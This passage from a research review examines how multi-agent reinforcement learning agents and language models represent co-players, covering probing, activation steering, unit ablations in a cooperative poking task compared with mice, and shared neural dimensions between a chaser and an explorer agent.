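Cao trained probes to predict the partner's corridor from the agent's hidden state at a given step. He scored them by macro F1, which combines the share of the probe's predictions for a corridor that were correct with the share of true cases it found, averaged over the three corridors. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores about a third. The score was 0.344 at step 0, before the partner had moved, and 0.903 by step 5.

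The rise shows that the hidden state gained information about the partner during the game. But Cao reports no comparison with the raw observations, and by step 5 the partner may already have been standing at the entrance to its corridor. In that case, the partner's position alone would have been enough for the probe.

For the intervention, Cao scaled the probe's weight vector for one corridor to match the size of the hidden state and added it to the agent's activations during a game. If the agent relied on this direction, it should have acted as if its partner were heading for that corridor. Its action probabilities shifted slightly at the step of the injection, but its longer-term behaviour stayed the same. Of the three directions, only the right-hand corridor's shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, and only by a factor of 1.35.

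The game itself may explain part of this failure. The agent's own goal is fixed, so even a fully misled agent would gain little by taking a different corridor. At most it might wait or go around its partner. It also still observes the partner's real movements, which could correct the false information a step later.

Cao also warns that both agents used the same weights, so any intent decoded from the network could be an artefact of the shared parameters. A direct leak of the partner's goal doesn't fit his data, because it should have been visible at step 0, when the probe did no better than chance. But a network that controls both agents already contains whatever it needs to steer towards each corridor, and it could process a partner's movements with the same features it uses for the agent's own. This would work only as long as the partner behaves as the agent itself would. A probe can't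 distinguish this reuse of features from a learned model of someone else. Cao plans to train the agents with separate weights. Testing them with partners from another training run would be a further check.

### A direction that the policy does not read

Cao prefers a geometric explanation for the failed injection. The probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor, but the policy may use a different direction. This can happen even in a hidden state with only two activations.

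Suppose a co-player heads left or right and an obstacle stands on the left or right, with all four combinations equally common. The policy's probability of stepping left rises with *h*₁ and does not depend on *h*₂.

| Co-player heads | Obstacle | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Probe: 0.25*h*₁ + 5*h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
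| Left | Left | −4 | 0 | −1 |

The probe predicts perfectly, outputting 1 whenever the co-player heads right and −1 whenever it heads left. However, its direction is (0.25, 5), which is 87° away from the *h*₁ axis. A step of length 1 in this direction raises *h*₁ by only 0.05, when *h*₁ normally ranges from −4 to 4. Raising *h*₁ by 4 this way would push *h*₂ to about 80, although *h*₂ never exceeds 0.2 in normal play.

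In this example, the policy does use information about the co-player, but *h*₁ mixes it with information about the obstacle. The probe gives *h*₂ a large weight because *h*₂ lets it cancel out the obstacle information in *h*₁.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, a workshop paper, derive the rule behind these weights. When activations along different directions are uncorrelated, as they are here, a least-squares probe gives each direction the weight

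*w* = cov(*h*, *f*) / var(*h*)

where *f* is the fact to be predicted. For *h*₁ this is 2/8, or 0.25, and for *h*₂ it is 0.1/0.02, or 5. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a huge weight from a faint correlation with the target, whether or not the network makes any use of it.

Ridge regression counteracts this by penalising large weights, which in effect adds a constant to each variance. With a constant of 1, the weights in the example become 0.22 and 0.10. The probe's direction is then only 24° from the *h*₁ axis, and a step of length 1 raises *h*₁ by 0.91. The predictions are less exact, but the direction is far more useful for steering.

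Emneby and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. In a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a random process, the unpenalised probe predicted best, but it lay 89.8° from the directions they found by optimising the effect of interventions. Steering with it produced an error about a hundred times larger than steering with a ridge probe. They also tried to change the birth year that the language model Llama-2-7B gave for a person. The ridge probe roughly halved the error, while the unpenalised probe did no better than leaving the model alone. They had to choose the strength of the penalty by testing interventions, because the most accurate probe did not steer best.

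This may have happened in Cao's experiment, but nobody has tested it. He fitted a logistic regression, not a least-squares probe, and doesn't say whether he penalised the weights.

### Plans that did change behaviour

Cao modelled his experiment on a successful one by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a single agent in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can get stuck permanently, so planning ahead helps.

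Their recurrent network also keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. For every square, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square and did far better than a probe on the raw observation. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

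They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction to the square where the long route begins. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
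|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size also diverted the agent in about 30% of the levels that tested its own route, and their success varied widely from one vector to the next. This comparison makes the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer less impressive. In the third layer, the difference from random vectors is large for both kinds of route.

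Bush and colleagues' experiment differed from Cao's in three ways that made success more likely. They altered the agent's plans for its own movements, which affect its choice of action much more directly than a partner's destination does. They repeated the "never" part of the intervention at every step, so the network was less likely to undo it. Every level also had a second route that solved the puzzle, so a change of plan would show in the agent's behaviour.

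This kind of intervention can also fail without a co-player. In another single-agent experiment, described in the forum post *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent*, probes accurately predicted the agent's current goal, but so did probes on its observations. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

### Decoding and altering information about others

Research from 2025 and 2026 nearly repeats the Sokoban result for co-players, but with important differences. Some studies only decode information from the network. Sun and colleagues, for instance, matched their network's learned concepts to individual teammates and enemies by measuring how strongly each concept affects the network's reconstruction of each part of the observation. This shows which concept carries information about "teammate 1", but not whether that information includes where the teammate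 will go next.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Overcooked with partners who differ in how fast they prepare ingredients and how fast they serve soup. The agent can tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. No single observation reveals the partner's speeds. Probes on the agent's hidden state predicted them no better than chance at the start of a game, but improved as it went on. The probes did much worse on an agent that had met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign them jobs.

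That comparison suggests that the agent retains what it needs for assigning jobs rather than everything it sees. But an agent that assigns jobs well gives a fast server more serving to do, so a probe might instead infer the partner's speed from the agent's record of its own decisions. When Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a game with one of the opposite abilities, the agent reassigned the jobs and its hidden states moved towards those typical of the new partner. The researchers did not alter the hidden states directly.

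Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did both, but in a network that only observes. They trained transformers to predict sequences produced by two simple automata that respond to each other's output. Linear probes recovered a separate estimate of each automaton's internal state almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the estimate for one automaton with one from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should have been if the new estimate were correct. This did not work for every pair of automata they tried. The transformers were trained only to predict, so information about each automaton was directly useful. A policy can often earn its reward without such information, as agent 3 did by always going to landmark 3.

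Language models in strategic games do act, and the results there are more like Cao's. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the weights of linear probes as steering vectors to test whether the beliefs the probes had decoded affect the models' choices. They did, but only weakly. In a variant of poker, one model converted beliefs into actions at a rate close to the 50% expected by chance.

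*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in games with several players, changing an action alters the history on which all later decisions depend. An experimenter who checks only the next output may miss the main effect of an intervention. Cao looked at both the next action and later behaviour, whereas the interventions by Ehrlich and colleagues concern only the next prediction.

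Researchers have changed the joint behaviour of cooperating agents by ablating units, but this is not the same as rewriting the information an agent has stored about its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose starting an agent with the hidden state from an earlier game to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Their experiment could be adapted to rewrite the stored information by using the hidden state from a game with the opposite kind of partner. An agent that relies on this information should then begin by giving its new partner the wrong job.

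## Units that wait for the co-player in a joint task

Silencing units is simpler than rewriting the information they carry, and it has produced one of the clearest links between particular units and an agent's behaviour towards a co-player. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents on a task, modelled on an experiment with mice, in which each agent had to time its move to the other's. They then silenced the units that seemed to handle the timing. Most of their analysis methods come from neuroscience.

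### Two ports and one reward

The agents move on a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a barrier down the middle, so each has a strip of 4 by 8 to itself. Each strip contains a port in the top half and a water point in the bottom half. An agent "pokes" by stepping onto its port and drinks by stepping onto its water point. (The mice poked their noses into a hole.) A poke counts only if the co-player pokes within two steps of it. Over an episode, the reward is

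reward = 4 × correct trials − 0.5 × misses − 0.1 × steps

A correct trial gives a reward of 2 for the poke and 2 for the drink that follows. A poke that the other agent does not match in time is a miss, and its penalty equals that of five steps. Each step carries the same penalty whether the agent walks or stands still. After every correct trial, the ports and water points move to new random squares, so a fixed route or rhythm will not keep the two agents synchronized. In the landmark game, such habits let agents succeed without watching each other.

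Each agent has a recurrent network with a hidden state of 256 units. The network receives the positions of both agents, both ports and the agent's own water point. One linear layer turns the hidden state into scores for five actions, which are moving in each of the four directions and standing still. Another estimates the value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The two agents share no weights and learn separately, so features for a co-player can't be an artefact of shared parameters, as Cao worried they might be.

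Training had two phases of 4,000 iterations each. In the solo phase, an agent earned 4 for each poke and drink of its own, whatever the co-player did. In the joint phase, the rule above applied. Most of the findings compare 20 agents, in 10 pairs, between the two phases. The same agents went through both phases, so the joint-phase networks differ in amount of training as well as in reward rule. With the mice, Jiang and colleagues controlled for extra training by letting a separate group poke for individual rewards for 30 more sessions. The matching control for the agents would be another 4,000 iterations of solo training.

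### Waiting and watching

After the joint phase, the two agents tended to poke at about the same time. When one agent poked, the other was on average less than one step from its own port and moving towards it. After the solo phase, the other agent could be almost anywhere in its strip when the first one poked.

The agents coordinated by waiting: an agent that was ahead stood still or backed away from its port while its co-player was still far from the other port. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues took moments when one agent was at least two steps ahead and calculated how much the gap shrank with each step. The gap shrank before correct pokes, but not before misses or in the solo phase. Agents that closed the gap more earned more reward with co-players from other pairs, although this accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their rewards.

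Jiang and colleagues then deleted the co-player's position from the input of trained agents. The number of correct trials fell sharply in the joint phase, while solo agents did as well as before. Deleting an input can disrupt a network simply because the network wasn't trained on such inputs. But agents trained without the co-player's position from the start never learned to coordinate either, although they did learn to drink on their own.

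In both phases, an agent's value estimate rose as it approached and made its own poke, then dropped. When the co-player poked, the estimate stayed flat in the solo phase but rose in the joint phase. This rise was large when the agent was one or two steps from its own port, but when it was about three or more steps away, the estimate was no different from that in the solo phase.

The reward rule explains this pattern without assuming that the agent has come to value what its co-player does. If the co-player pokes when the agent is two steps from its port, the agent can still arrive in time and collect its own 4 points, but if the agent is further away, the co-player's poke is a miss. An accurate forecast of the agent's own reward would therefore rise in the first case and stay flat in the second. The value estimate also does not choose the agent's actions. It and the policy are separate outputs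 of the same hidden state, so the estimate shows that the hidden state contains this information but not that the policy relies on it.

### How much activity follows the co-player

When two agents walk to their ports together, their positions are correlated, so a unit that responded only to the agent's own position would also correlate with the co-player's. Jiang and colleagues calculated unique explained variance to separate the effects of the two positions.

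They used partial least squares regression, which looks for combinations of positions and combinations of units that vary together. It gives the share *V* of the variation in the hidden state that both agents' positions explain. They then shuffled the co-player's positions in time, so that these no longer matched the activity, and fitted the regression again. The co-player's unique share is the loss:

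*U*(co-player) = *V*(own, co-player) − *V*(own, shuffled co-player)

For instance, if the two positions together explained 50% of the variation, and shuffling the co-player's positions reduced this to 42%, the co-player's unique share would be 8%. Shuffling the agent's own positions instead gives the agent's unique share.

The co-player's unique share was higher in the joint phase than in the solo phase, and the agent's own share was lower. The network receives the same kind of input in both phases, so passing that input along would not explain the difference. The difference also fits the result of Mon-Williams and colleagues in Overcooked, where information about a partner was weaker in agents that had no way of using it. But the co-player's share was still small, at most about 15% in the plotted results. The agent's own share may have fallen partly because its position varies less when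 it stands still near its port to wait.

Jiang and colleagues describe these findings as consistent with those in mice, but this is true only of the co-player's share. In the mouse experiment, they compared a transparent divider with an opaque one. The share explained by the animal's own position was, if anything, slightly higher when the mice could see each other and cooperate.

### Hold units and proceed units

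An agent near its port has to decide whether to poke now or wait. Jiang and colleagues looked for units whose activity tracked two situations, one where the agent should poke and one where it should wait. Let *d* be the agent's distance from its port and *D* the co-player's distance from the other port.

- Hold units correlate with the difference *D* − *d*. They are most active when the agent is near its port and the co-player is far from the other one.
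- Proceed units correlate with both distances and become more active as both shrink, which happens when the two agents approach their ports together.

A unit counted only if its correlation was stronger than nearly all the correlations obtained by randomly shifting its activity in time. Both kinds of unit were more common after the joint phase than after the solo phase.

Suppose the agent is one step from its port and its co-player is five steps from the other. If the co-player walks straight there, it will poke on step 5, so the agent's poke will count if it falls from step 3 to step 7. The difference *D* − *d* is 4, and the hold units are active. If the agent pokes on step 1, it gets a miss and loses 0.5. If it stands still for two steps, it loses 0.2, and the co-player is then three steps from its port. The difference has fallen to 2, so the hold units are less active, and the combined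 distance has fallen from 6 to 4, so the proceed units are more active. The agent steps onto its port on step 3, the co-player arrives two steps later, and the trial is correct.

Without the hold units, the agent should poke on step 1, because nothing would signal that the co-player is absent. If it lacked the proceed units instead, it should still be standing beside its port when the co-player arrives.

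However, a unit could meet these definitions while ignoring the co-player. Suppose a unit responds only to how close the agent is to its own port. Its activity follows −*d*, one of the two terms in the hold variable, *D* − *d*. If the two distances are independent and have equal variance, the unit's correlation with the hold variable is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it could easily qualify as a hold unit. When two agents approach their ports in step, the same unit's activity also correlates with the co-player's distance, so it could qualify as a proceed unit. Correlation alone therefore cannot show that these units combine information about both agents.

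### Silencing the units

To test what the units do, Jiang and colleagues ranked them by the strength of their correlations and set the activations of the top 1 to 40 in each network to zero. They then ran the agents for 10 episodes of 200 steps.

| Units silenced | Total pokes | Correct trials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 73% fewer | Fewer | No increase |
| Hold | Little change | Fewer | More |
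| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Removing either kind of unit reduced the number of correct trials. Agents without proceed units mostly stopped poking, while agents without hold units poked about as often as before but mistimed more of their pokes. Both results match the predictions for the worked example. Removing proceed units did not increase misses, which makes sense because both agents in a pair had lost them. If only one had, its co-player would probably have kept poking alone, and those pokes would have been misses.

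The random units served as a control for general damage, but silencing the same number of units in each group would not make the comparison fair. A unit whose activity varies between 0 and 4 contributes far more to the action scores than one that varies between 0 and 0.1. If hold units were more active, removing them would do more damage regardless of what information they carried. Jiang and colleagues therefore added random units until they matched the variance of the hold or proceed units. Silencing these random units still had little effect.

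This variance-matched control rules out the explanation that the network had just lost a lot of activity. But the random units came from those with no significant correlation with the task variables, so other simple explanations remain. The 73% drop in pokes could mean that proceed units help the agent coordinate, or that they help it walk to the port. A stricter control would silence units that follow only the agent's own distance from its port. Silencing the proceed units in agents that earn rewards on their own could also help distinguish the two explanations. If those agents still poked normally, the proceed units would be specific to the joint task.

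The hold units are the more convincing case. After removing them, the agents poked as often as before and only their timing got worse. An agent that had lost track of its own port should have poked less, so the result is hard to explain unless some of the removed units carried information about the co-player that the policy used.

Another check would be to look at the weights from each unit to the action scores. The network is simple enough that each unit directly affects each action's score through one fixed weight, so a unit that makes the agent wait should tend to raise the score for standing still relative to other actions. This check would miss indirect effects, since units can also act through the next hidden state.

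It is less clear whether the same units have the same function with unfamiliar co-players. After the joint phase, Jiang and colleagues added a stage in which agents met a different co-player from a pool each episode, and the agents could then coordinate with agents they had never met. The paper reports this result for the agents' behaviour, but its ablations are for pairs. *Learning to work with others*, a related doctoral thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, approached the problem of new co-players using agents with two attention heads, components that select which parts of the input to process. One head came to focus on the co-player and the other on the rest of the environment, and these agents coped better with new social situations than agents with a single head.

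### The mice

The idea of looking for hold and proceed decisions came from the mouse experiment. Two thirsty mice, on either side of a transparent divider, received water only if both poked their noses into their ports within a set time, which Jiang and colleagues shortened from 3 seconds to 0.75. After training, 76% of pairs did this more often than chance. They learned to approach their partner, wait for it and touch noses through holes in the divider. The researchers recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a brain region involved in social decisions, in 17 pairs, and could decode from their activity whether a mouse was correctly holding back or correctly proceeding. An opaque divider cut the fraction of neurons that followed the partner's position by 76%, but the fraction that followed the mouse's own position by only 23%. Silencing the region with light for one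 second before a poke made success less likely, but silencing it afterwards had no effect. Because this silenced ACC neurons of every kind, Jiang and colleagues could not say what the hold or proceed neurons contributed. In the artificial agents, they could remove the hold or proceed units alone. The brain activity behind coordination may also depend on an animal's role. In *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*, pairs of mice that foraged together settled into leaders and followers, and disrupting a nearby region impaired cooperation mainly when done to followers.

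### Coordination without temptation

UCLA Health's press statement, *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, relates the findings to social conflict and international diplomacy, and quotes the senior author, Weizhe Hong, on "fundamental computational principles underlying cooperation". The paper itself studies a more specific kind, "mutualism-based cooperation", in which individuals coordinate their actions in real time for immediate shared benefits.

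The reward rule shows how much this leaves out. When both agents are beside their ports, each can poke or hold back. Leaving aside the cost of steps, the payoffs are:

| | Co-player pokes | Co-player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pokes | 4, 4 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Agent holds back | −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Jiang and colleagues write that the agents lost reward when either of them poked outside the window, so a miss penalizes both. If poking counts as cooperation, *R* is 4, *P* is 0, and *S* and *T* are both −0.5. The condition for greed, *T* > *R*, fails by a wide margin. The condition for fear, *P* > *S*, holds by half a point, so the game just meets the inequalities that Leibo and colleagues use to define a social dilemma. But both agents receive the same payoff in every cell, so neither can gain by making the other lose. An agent that holds back at the wrong moment has made a mistake that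 reduces both agents' rewards equally.

Jiang and colleagues trained pairs in which one agent received random rewards unrelated to its actions, while the other kept its original rewards. The second agent learned to poke, but the pair never learned to coordinate. Jiang and colleagues conclude that coordination requires both agents to be motivated. This is a reasonable reading, but the unmotivated agent also had no incentive to defect, or to learn any other particular behaviour.

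Adding a safe alternative would move the task a small step towards a dilemma. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two agents on a grid can catch a moving stag together or a stationary hare alone. They learned with the same algorithm as Jiang and colleagues' agents. Those that started near the hares learned very early in training to catch them, unless the researchers had built social preferences into their rewards. An agent that waits for a co-player in such a game gives up the chance to eat a hare in the meantime. Hold units that kept an agent beside the stag would have to outweigh whatever drew it towards the hare.

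### The same analysis in a social dilemma

The harder case is a game in which an agent can exploit a cooperative co-player. Suppose the arena stayed the same but the payoffs became those of the prisoner's dilemma, with poking as cooperation. Each agent would earn 3 if both poked, but an agent that held back while the other poked would earn 5.

An agent one step from its port, with its co-player five steps from the other, now has two possible reasons to wait. It may intend to poke when the co-player arrives, or to let the co-player poke alone and collect 5. Nearly everything that Jiang and colleagues measured could look alike in both agents:

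| Measurement | Agent that will cooperate | Agent that will exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour while the co-player is far away | Waits | Waits |
| Hold units | Active | Active |
| Activity that follows the co-player's position | Present | Present |
| Value estimate when the co-player pokes | Rises towards 3 | Rises towards 5 |

These are predictions from the payoffs, not experimental results. The value estimate would be the most misleading measurement, because when the co-player pokes, it would rise most sharply in the agent about to exploit the co-player.

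To find units specific to cooperation, a researcher would have to compare moments when both distances are the same but the agent's choice differs. This would require an agent that cooperates only some of the time, for example because some of its co-players retaliate and others never do. Units that predicted the choice across these moments would be candidates. Hold and proceed units would not help, because they are defined by distances alone.

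Silencing the candidate units would then have to change the agent's choice without disrupting its timing. If the agent still reached its port in step with its co-player but let the co-player poke alone, it would have lost something specific to cooperation. Arriving late or poking at random would show only a loss of coordination, which exploitation also requires. The control units would need to match the candidates in variance and in how closely their activity tracks the two agents' positions.

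A network may have no units that specifically wait for the co-player. Leibo and colleagues wrote that their agents have no internal variables that directly correspond to the traits social psychologists use to explain human cooperation, such as trust and concern for others. They were describing a simple design, not reporting what they found by inspecting the networks. But an agent can also cooperate because its estimate for one action is higher than for the others, and hundreds of units that also serve other functions can contribute to that estimate.

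The closest evidence from a real dilemma comes from monkeys. According to the review *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications*, some neurons in the ACC of monkeys playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma encoded the choice that the other monkey was about to make. Disrupting the region with electrical stimulation made mutual cooperation less frequent. This could mean that the monkeys became less willing to cooperate, or that they became worse at predicting each other and so less able to reciprocate.

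## Shared activity between a chaser and its target

Jiang and colleagues examined one network at a time for information about the other agent. A researcher can also record both networks during the same game and look for activity that rises and falls together. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), did this with pairs of mice and then with pairs of trained agents in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. The agents in their main experiment are rivals, so the experiment is a useful check on whether shared activity is related to cooperation.

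### A chase on a grid

Two agents move around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The explorer looks for tiles it has not yet visited, and the chaser tries to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each agent's reward depends on both new tiles and collisions, so the chaser can still earn reward when it has lost sight of the explorer.

Each agent sees a window of 7 by 7 tiles. Of its 200 input numbers, 100 mark its own tile, and the other 100 mark the co-player's tile or are all zero if the co-player is out of view. The input doesn't show which tiles the agent has already visited, so the agent can track them only in its hidden state. Like Jiang and colleagues' agents, the two agents have separate recurrent networks of 256 units, which output action scores (here for four moves) and a value estimate.

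Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs for 20,000 iterations of 4,000 steps, or 80 million steps per pair. As a control, they trained ten more pairs in a "non-social" version of the game, in which agents could not see each other and a collision earned no more reward than an uneventful step.

In the social version, chasers learned to keep the explorer in view and collided with it more and more often. Explorers' rewards rose steeply at first and then fell as the chasers improved. The non-social agents learned to find new tiles but collided about as often as untrained agents. Because an agent's score depends on how good its rival is, Zhang and colleagues also paired the agents with one that moved at random. Social chasers still collided with the random agent more often than non-social ones did. Social explorers kept further from it than non-social explorers did, but found fewer new tiles.

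### From two recordings to shared dimensions

A "dimension" here is a direction in the space of possible hidden states, which amounts to a weighted sum of units. The analysis looks for one weighted sum in the chaser and another in the explorer that vary together:

1. Record both hidden states at every step, and rescale each unit to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. With *T* steps, this gives a table *X* of *T* rows and 256 columns for the chaser, and a table *Y* of the same size for the explorer.
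2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix *C* = *X*ᵀ*Y*/*T*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the correlation between the chaser's unit *i* and the explorer's unit *j*.
3. Take the singular value decomposition *C* = *W*₁Δ*W*₂ᵀ. The first columns of *W*₁ and *W*₂ contain the weights of the two sums with the largest possible covariance, and the first number on the diagonal of Δ is that covariance. Later columns repeat this for directions at right angles to the earlier ones.
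4. Shift one recording in time against the other by a random amount and repeat the calculation, 10,000 times in all. A dimension counts as shared if both its covariance and its correlation exceed 97.5% of the values from the shifted data. The count stops at the first dimension that fails.
5. Take the shared dimensions out of each agent's activity. What remains is its unique subspace.

Shifting the recordings in time preserves the rhythm of each network's activity and breaks only the alignment between them. Two networks are therefore unlikely to pass the test just because their activity drifts slowly.

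In a small example, each network has two units, and the recording covers four steps:

| Step | Chaser unit 1 | Chaser unit 2 | Explorer unit 1 | Explorer unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each chaser unit has a correlation of 0.5 with each explorer unit, so all four entries of *C* are 0.5. The decomposition gives both agents the weights (0.71, 0.71), with a covariance of 1 for the first dimension and 0 for the second. Up to scale, the first dimension is the sum of an agent's two units. This sum is 2, 2, −2, −2 for both the chaser and the explorer, so the sums are perfectly correlated, although each pair of individual units has a correlation of only 0.5. The difference between the two units is 2, −2, 2, −2 for the chaser and 2, −2, −2, 2 for the explorer, and these are uncorrelated. In a recording long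 enough for the significance test, the sum would be the shared dimension and the difference would be the unique one.

### What the networks shared

Fully trained social pairs had significantly more shared dimensions than non-social pairs, and their activity in the first shared dimension was more strongly correlated. The units that contributed to the first shared dimension were largely different from those that contributed to the first unique one.

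According to the paper's abstract, shared activity emerged as social interactions did. This claim is based on comparing trained agents from the two versions of the game, not agents at earlier and later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues did track the "partner representation" through training. This is the share of an agent's activity that only its co-player's behaviour explains. They calculated it much as Jiang and colleagues calculated the co-player's unique share. For this test, they used only the activity that feeds into the four action scores.

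The partner representation grew during training in social chasers and shrank in non-social ones. Social chasers with a stronger partner representation collided with the explorer more often. In trained social agents, the co-player's behaviour explained more of the activity in the first shared dimension than in the hidden state as a whole.

Chasers had a stronger partner representation than explorers, even when Zhang and colleagues trained new agents with different reward values. This fits their roles, since a chaser has to follow every turn its target makes, whereas an explorer can find many new tiles while attending only occasionally to the chaser.

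### Common input and matched movement

Two networks can have correlated activity just because they receive similar input or their agents move in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations. They gave non-social agents a view of the co-player, either through the same 7-by-7 window or across the whole arena, and still found almost no shared dimensions. They also report that the shared dimensions did not simply arise from the two agents making identical moves.

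The methods section doesn't make clear whether the non-social agents trained with this view or received it only afterwards, which makes the first control less convincing. If they first saw their co-player after training, they would never have learned to process that part of their input. If they trained with the view, the result shows that a network doesn't develop shared activity from input that isn't useful for its task.

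This still leaves a simple form of common input. The two windows are the same size, so if each is centred on its agent, the agents always come into each other's view at the same moment. Each agent may have units that respond when the other is in view. These units would switch on and off together and produce a shared dimension, even though they would not encode what the other agent is doing. Non-social agents would have no reason to develop such units, even if they could see each other. Running the analysis only on steps when the agents can see each other would remove this signal.

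Zhang and colleagues tested the role of movement in more detail in the mice. They recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex while two mice that had never met moved freely around a cage for 20 minutes, and tracked 75 features of each animal's posture and movement. Coordinated movements made up only 9% of the variation in behaviour. In inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, behaviour could explain part of the shared activity. Movements of the partner that were not coordinated with the animal's own accounted for 20% of that part, so matched movement cannot be the whole explanation.

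But all the tracked behaviour of both mice explained only about 28% of the shared activity in these neurons. The rest could come from things the tracking did not capture, such as sounds, smells or a common level of arousal.

Another possible source of shared activity is the timing of the experiment, since both animals go through the same procedure at the same time. *Meso-Py*, a paper on imaging the brains of two mice whose heads are held still, checks this by pairing recordings from different trials that followed the same timetable. The average correlation between the brains of mice in the same trial was 0.19 while they interacted and about zero before and after. For recordings from different trials, the correlation during the interaction phase was only 0.02.

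### Removing the shared dimensions

The agents also allowed an experiment that is very hard to do in animals. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues took the chaser's weights for the top ten shared dimensions as the columns of a matrix *P*. In new games, before the network computed its action scores, they replaced the hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = (*I* − *PP*ᵀ)*h*

where *I* is the identity matrix. This sets the activity along those ten dimensions to zero and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged.

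In the two-unit example, removing the shared dimension changes the chaser's activations from (2, 0) to (1, −1) at step 1 and from (0, −2) to (1, −1) at step 3. The activations at the two steps are now identical, so the policy can no longer act differently at step 1 than at step 3.

After the removal, chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further from it on average. All three changes were statistically significant. As a control, Zhang and colleagues removed 25 random directions that did not overlap with the shared ones and carried about as much variance. This did not significantly reduce the chasers' social behaviour.

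The experiment shows that the policy uses something in these dimensions, but not that what it uses is specifically social. The four action scores depend on the hidden state only through four weighted sums, and random directions matched for variance may contribute less to those sums than the shared dimensions do. As with the proceed units, removing the shared dimensions may simply have made the agents worse at moving around, and the three behavioural measures cannot rule this out. Counting how many new tiles the altered chasers found would help, because finding tiles does not require the explorer.

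A press statement, UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, goes further and presents the result as direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". The agents' design rules out a literal reading. A chaser's move depends on its own hidden state, which depends on what it has observed and done. It has no access to the explorer's activations, so the correlation between the two networks cannot affect its move. The information in the chaser's own half of the shared dimension, such as where the explorer is, can affect the move, and would presumably guide the chaser just as well if the explorer were a simple script with no network.

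### Rivals, fighting mice and shared coins

The chaser gains by blocking the explorer, yet their networks share activity. Similarly, mouse pairs that spent more of their time attacking had a larger shared subspace in their inhibitory neurons. The proportion of time spent attacking accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the subspace's size between pairs. Activity in these neurons was also more strongly correlated between the two brains during aggression than during other social behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fighting requires each animal to pay close attention to the other. Mice that tended to chase their partners also had a stronger partner representation, as the artificial chasers did.

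Shared activity therefore seems to indicate that two agents are closely engaged, whether or not the interaction is friendly. *Meso-Py* is consistent with this, since the correlation in brain activity between cagemates did not differ significantly from that between mice from different cages.

Zhang and colleagues also found shared dimensions in three other games, with different mixtures of common and conflicting interests:

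- In the first, both agents earn 1 when they interact cooperatively and 0.1 for exploring alone.
- The second is the Coin Game that Foerster and colleagues used, where an agent can take its co-player's coins at the co-player's expense.
- The third pits a gatherer against a capturer. An acorn is worth up to 18 points to the gatherer, against 1 for an apple, but eating it leaves the gatherer unable to move for several steps. It can carry the acorn to a safe zone first.

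The Coin Game would allow the most direct test of whether any of the shared activity is specific to cooperation. Every pair plays by the same rules, but some pairs might leave each other's coins alone while others take whatever they can reach. If partners attended to each other equally in both kinds of pair, but the shared dimensions still differed between the two kinds, the difference could reflect cooperation. The main text reports only that shared dimensions were present in all three games.

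### Synchrony between language models

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in conversations between language models. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, they had models play characters in Sotopia, a simulated environment of everyday social situations. In one scenario, two friends decide what music to listen to, and in another, a buyer and a seller haggle over a sofa. Each model has its own character and a goal hidden from the other. The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in all 21 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself. They recorded the activations in every layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its reply.

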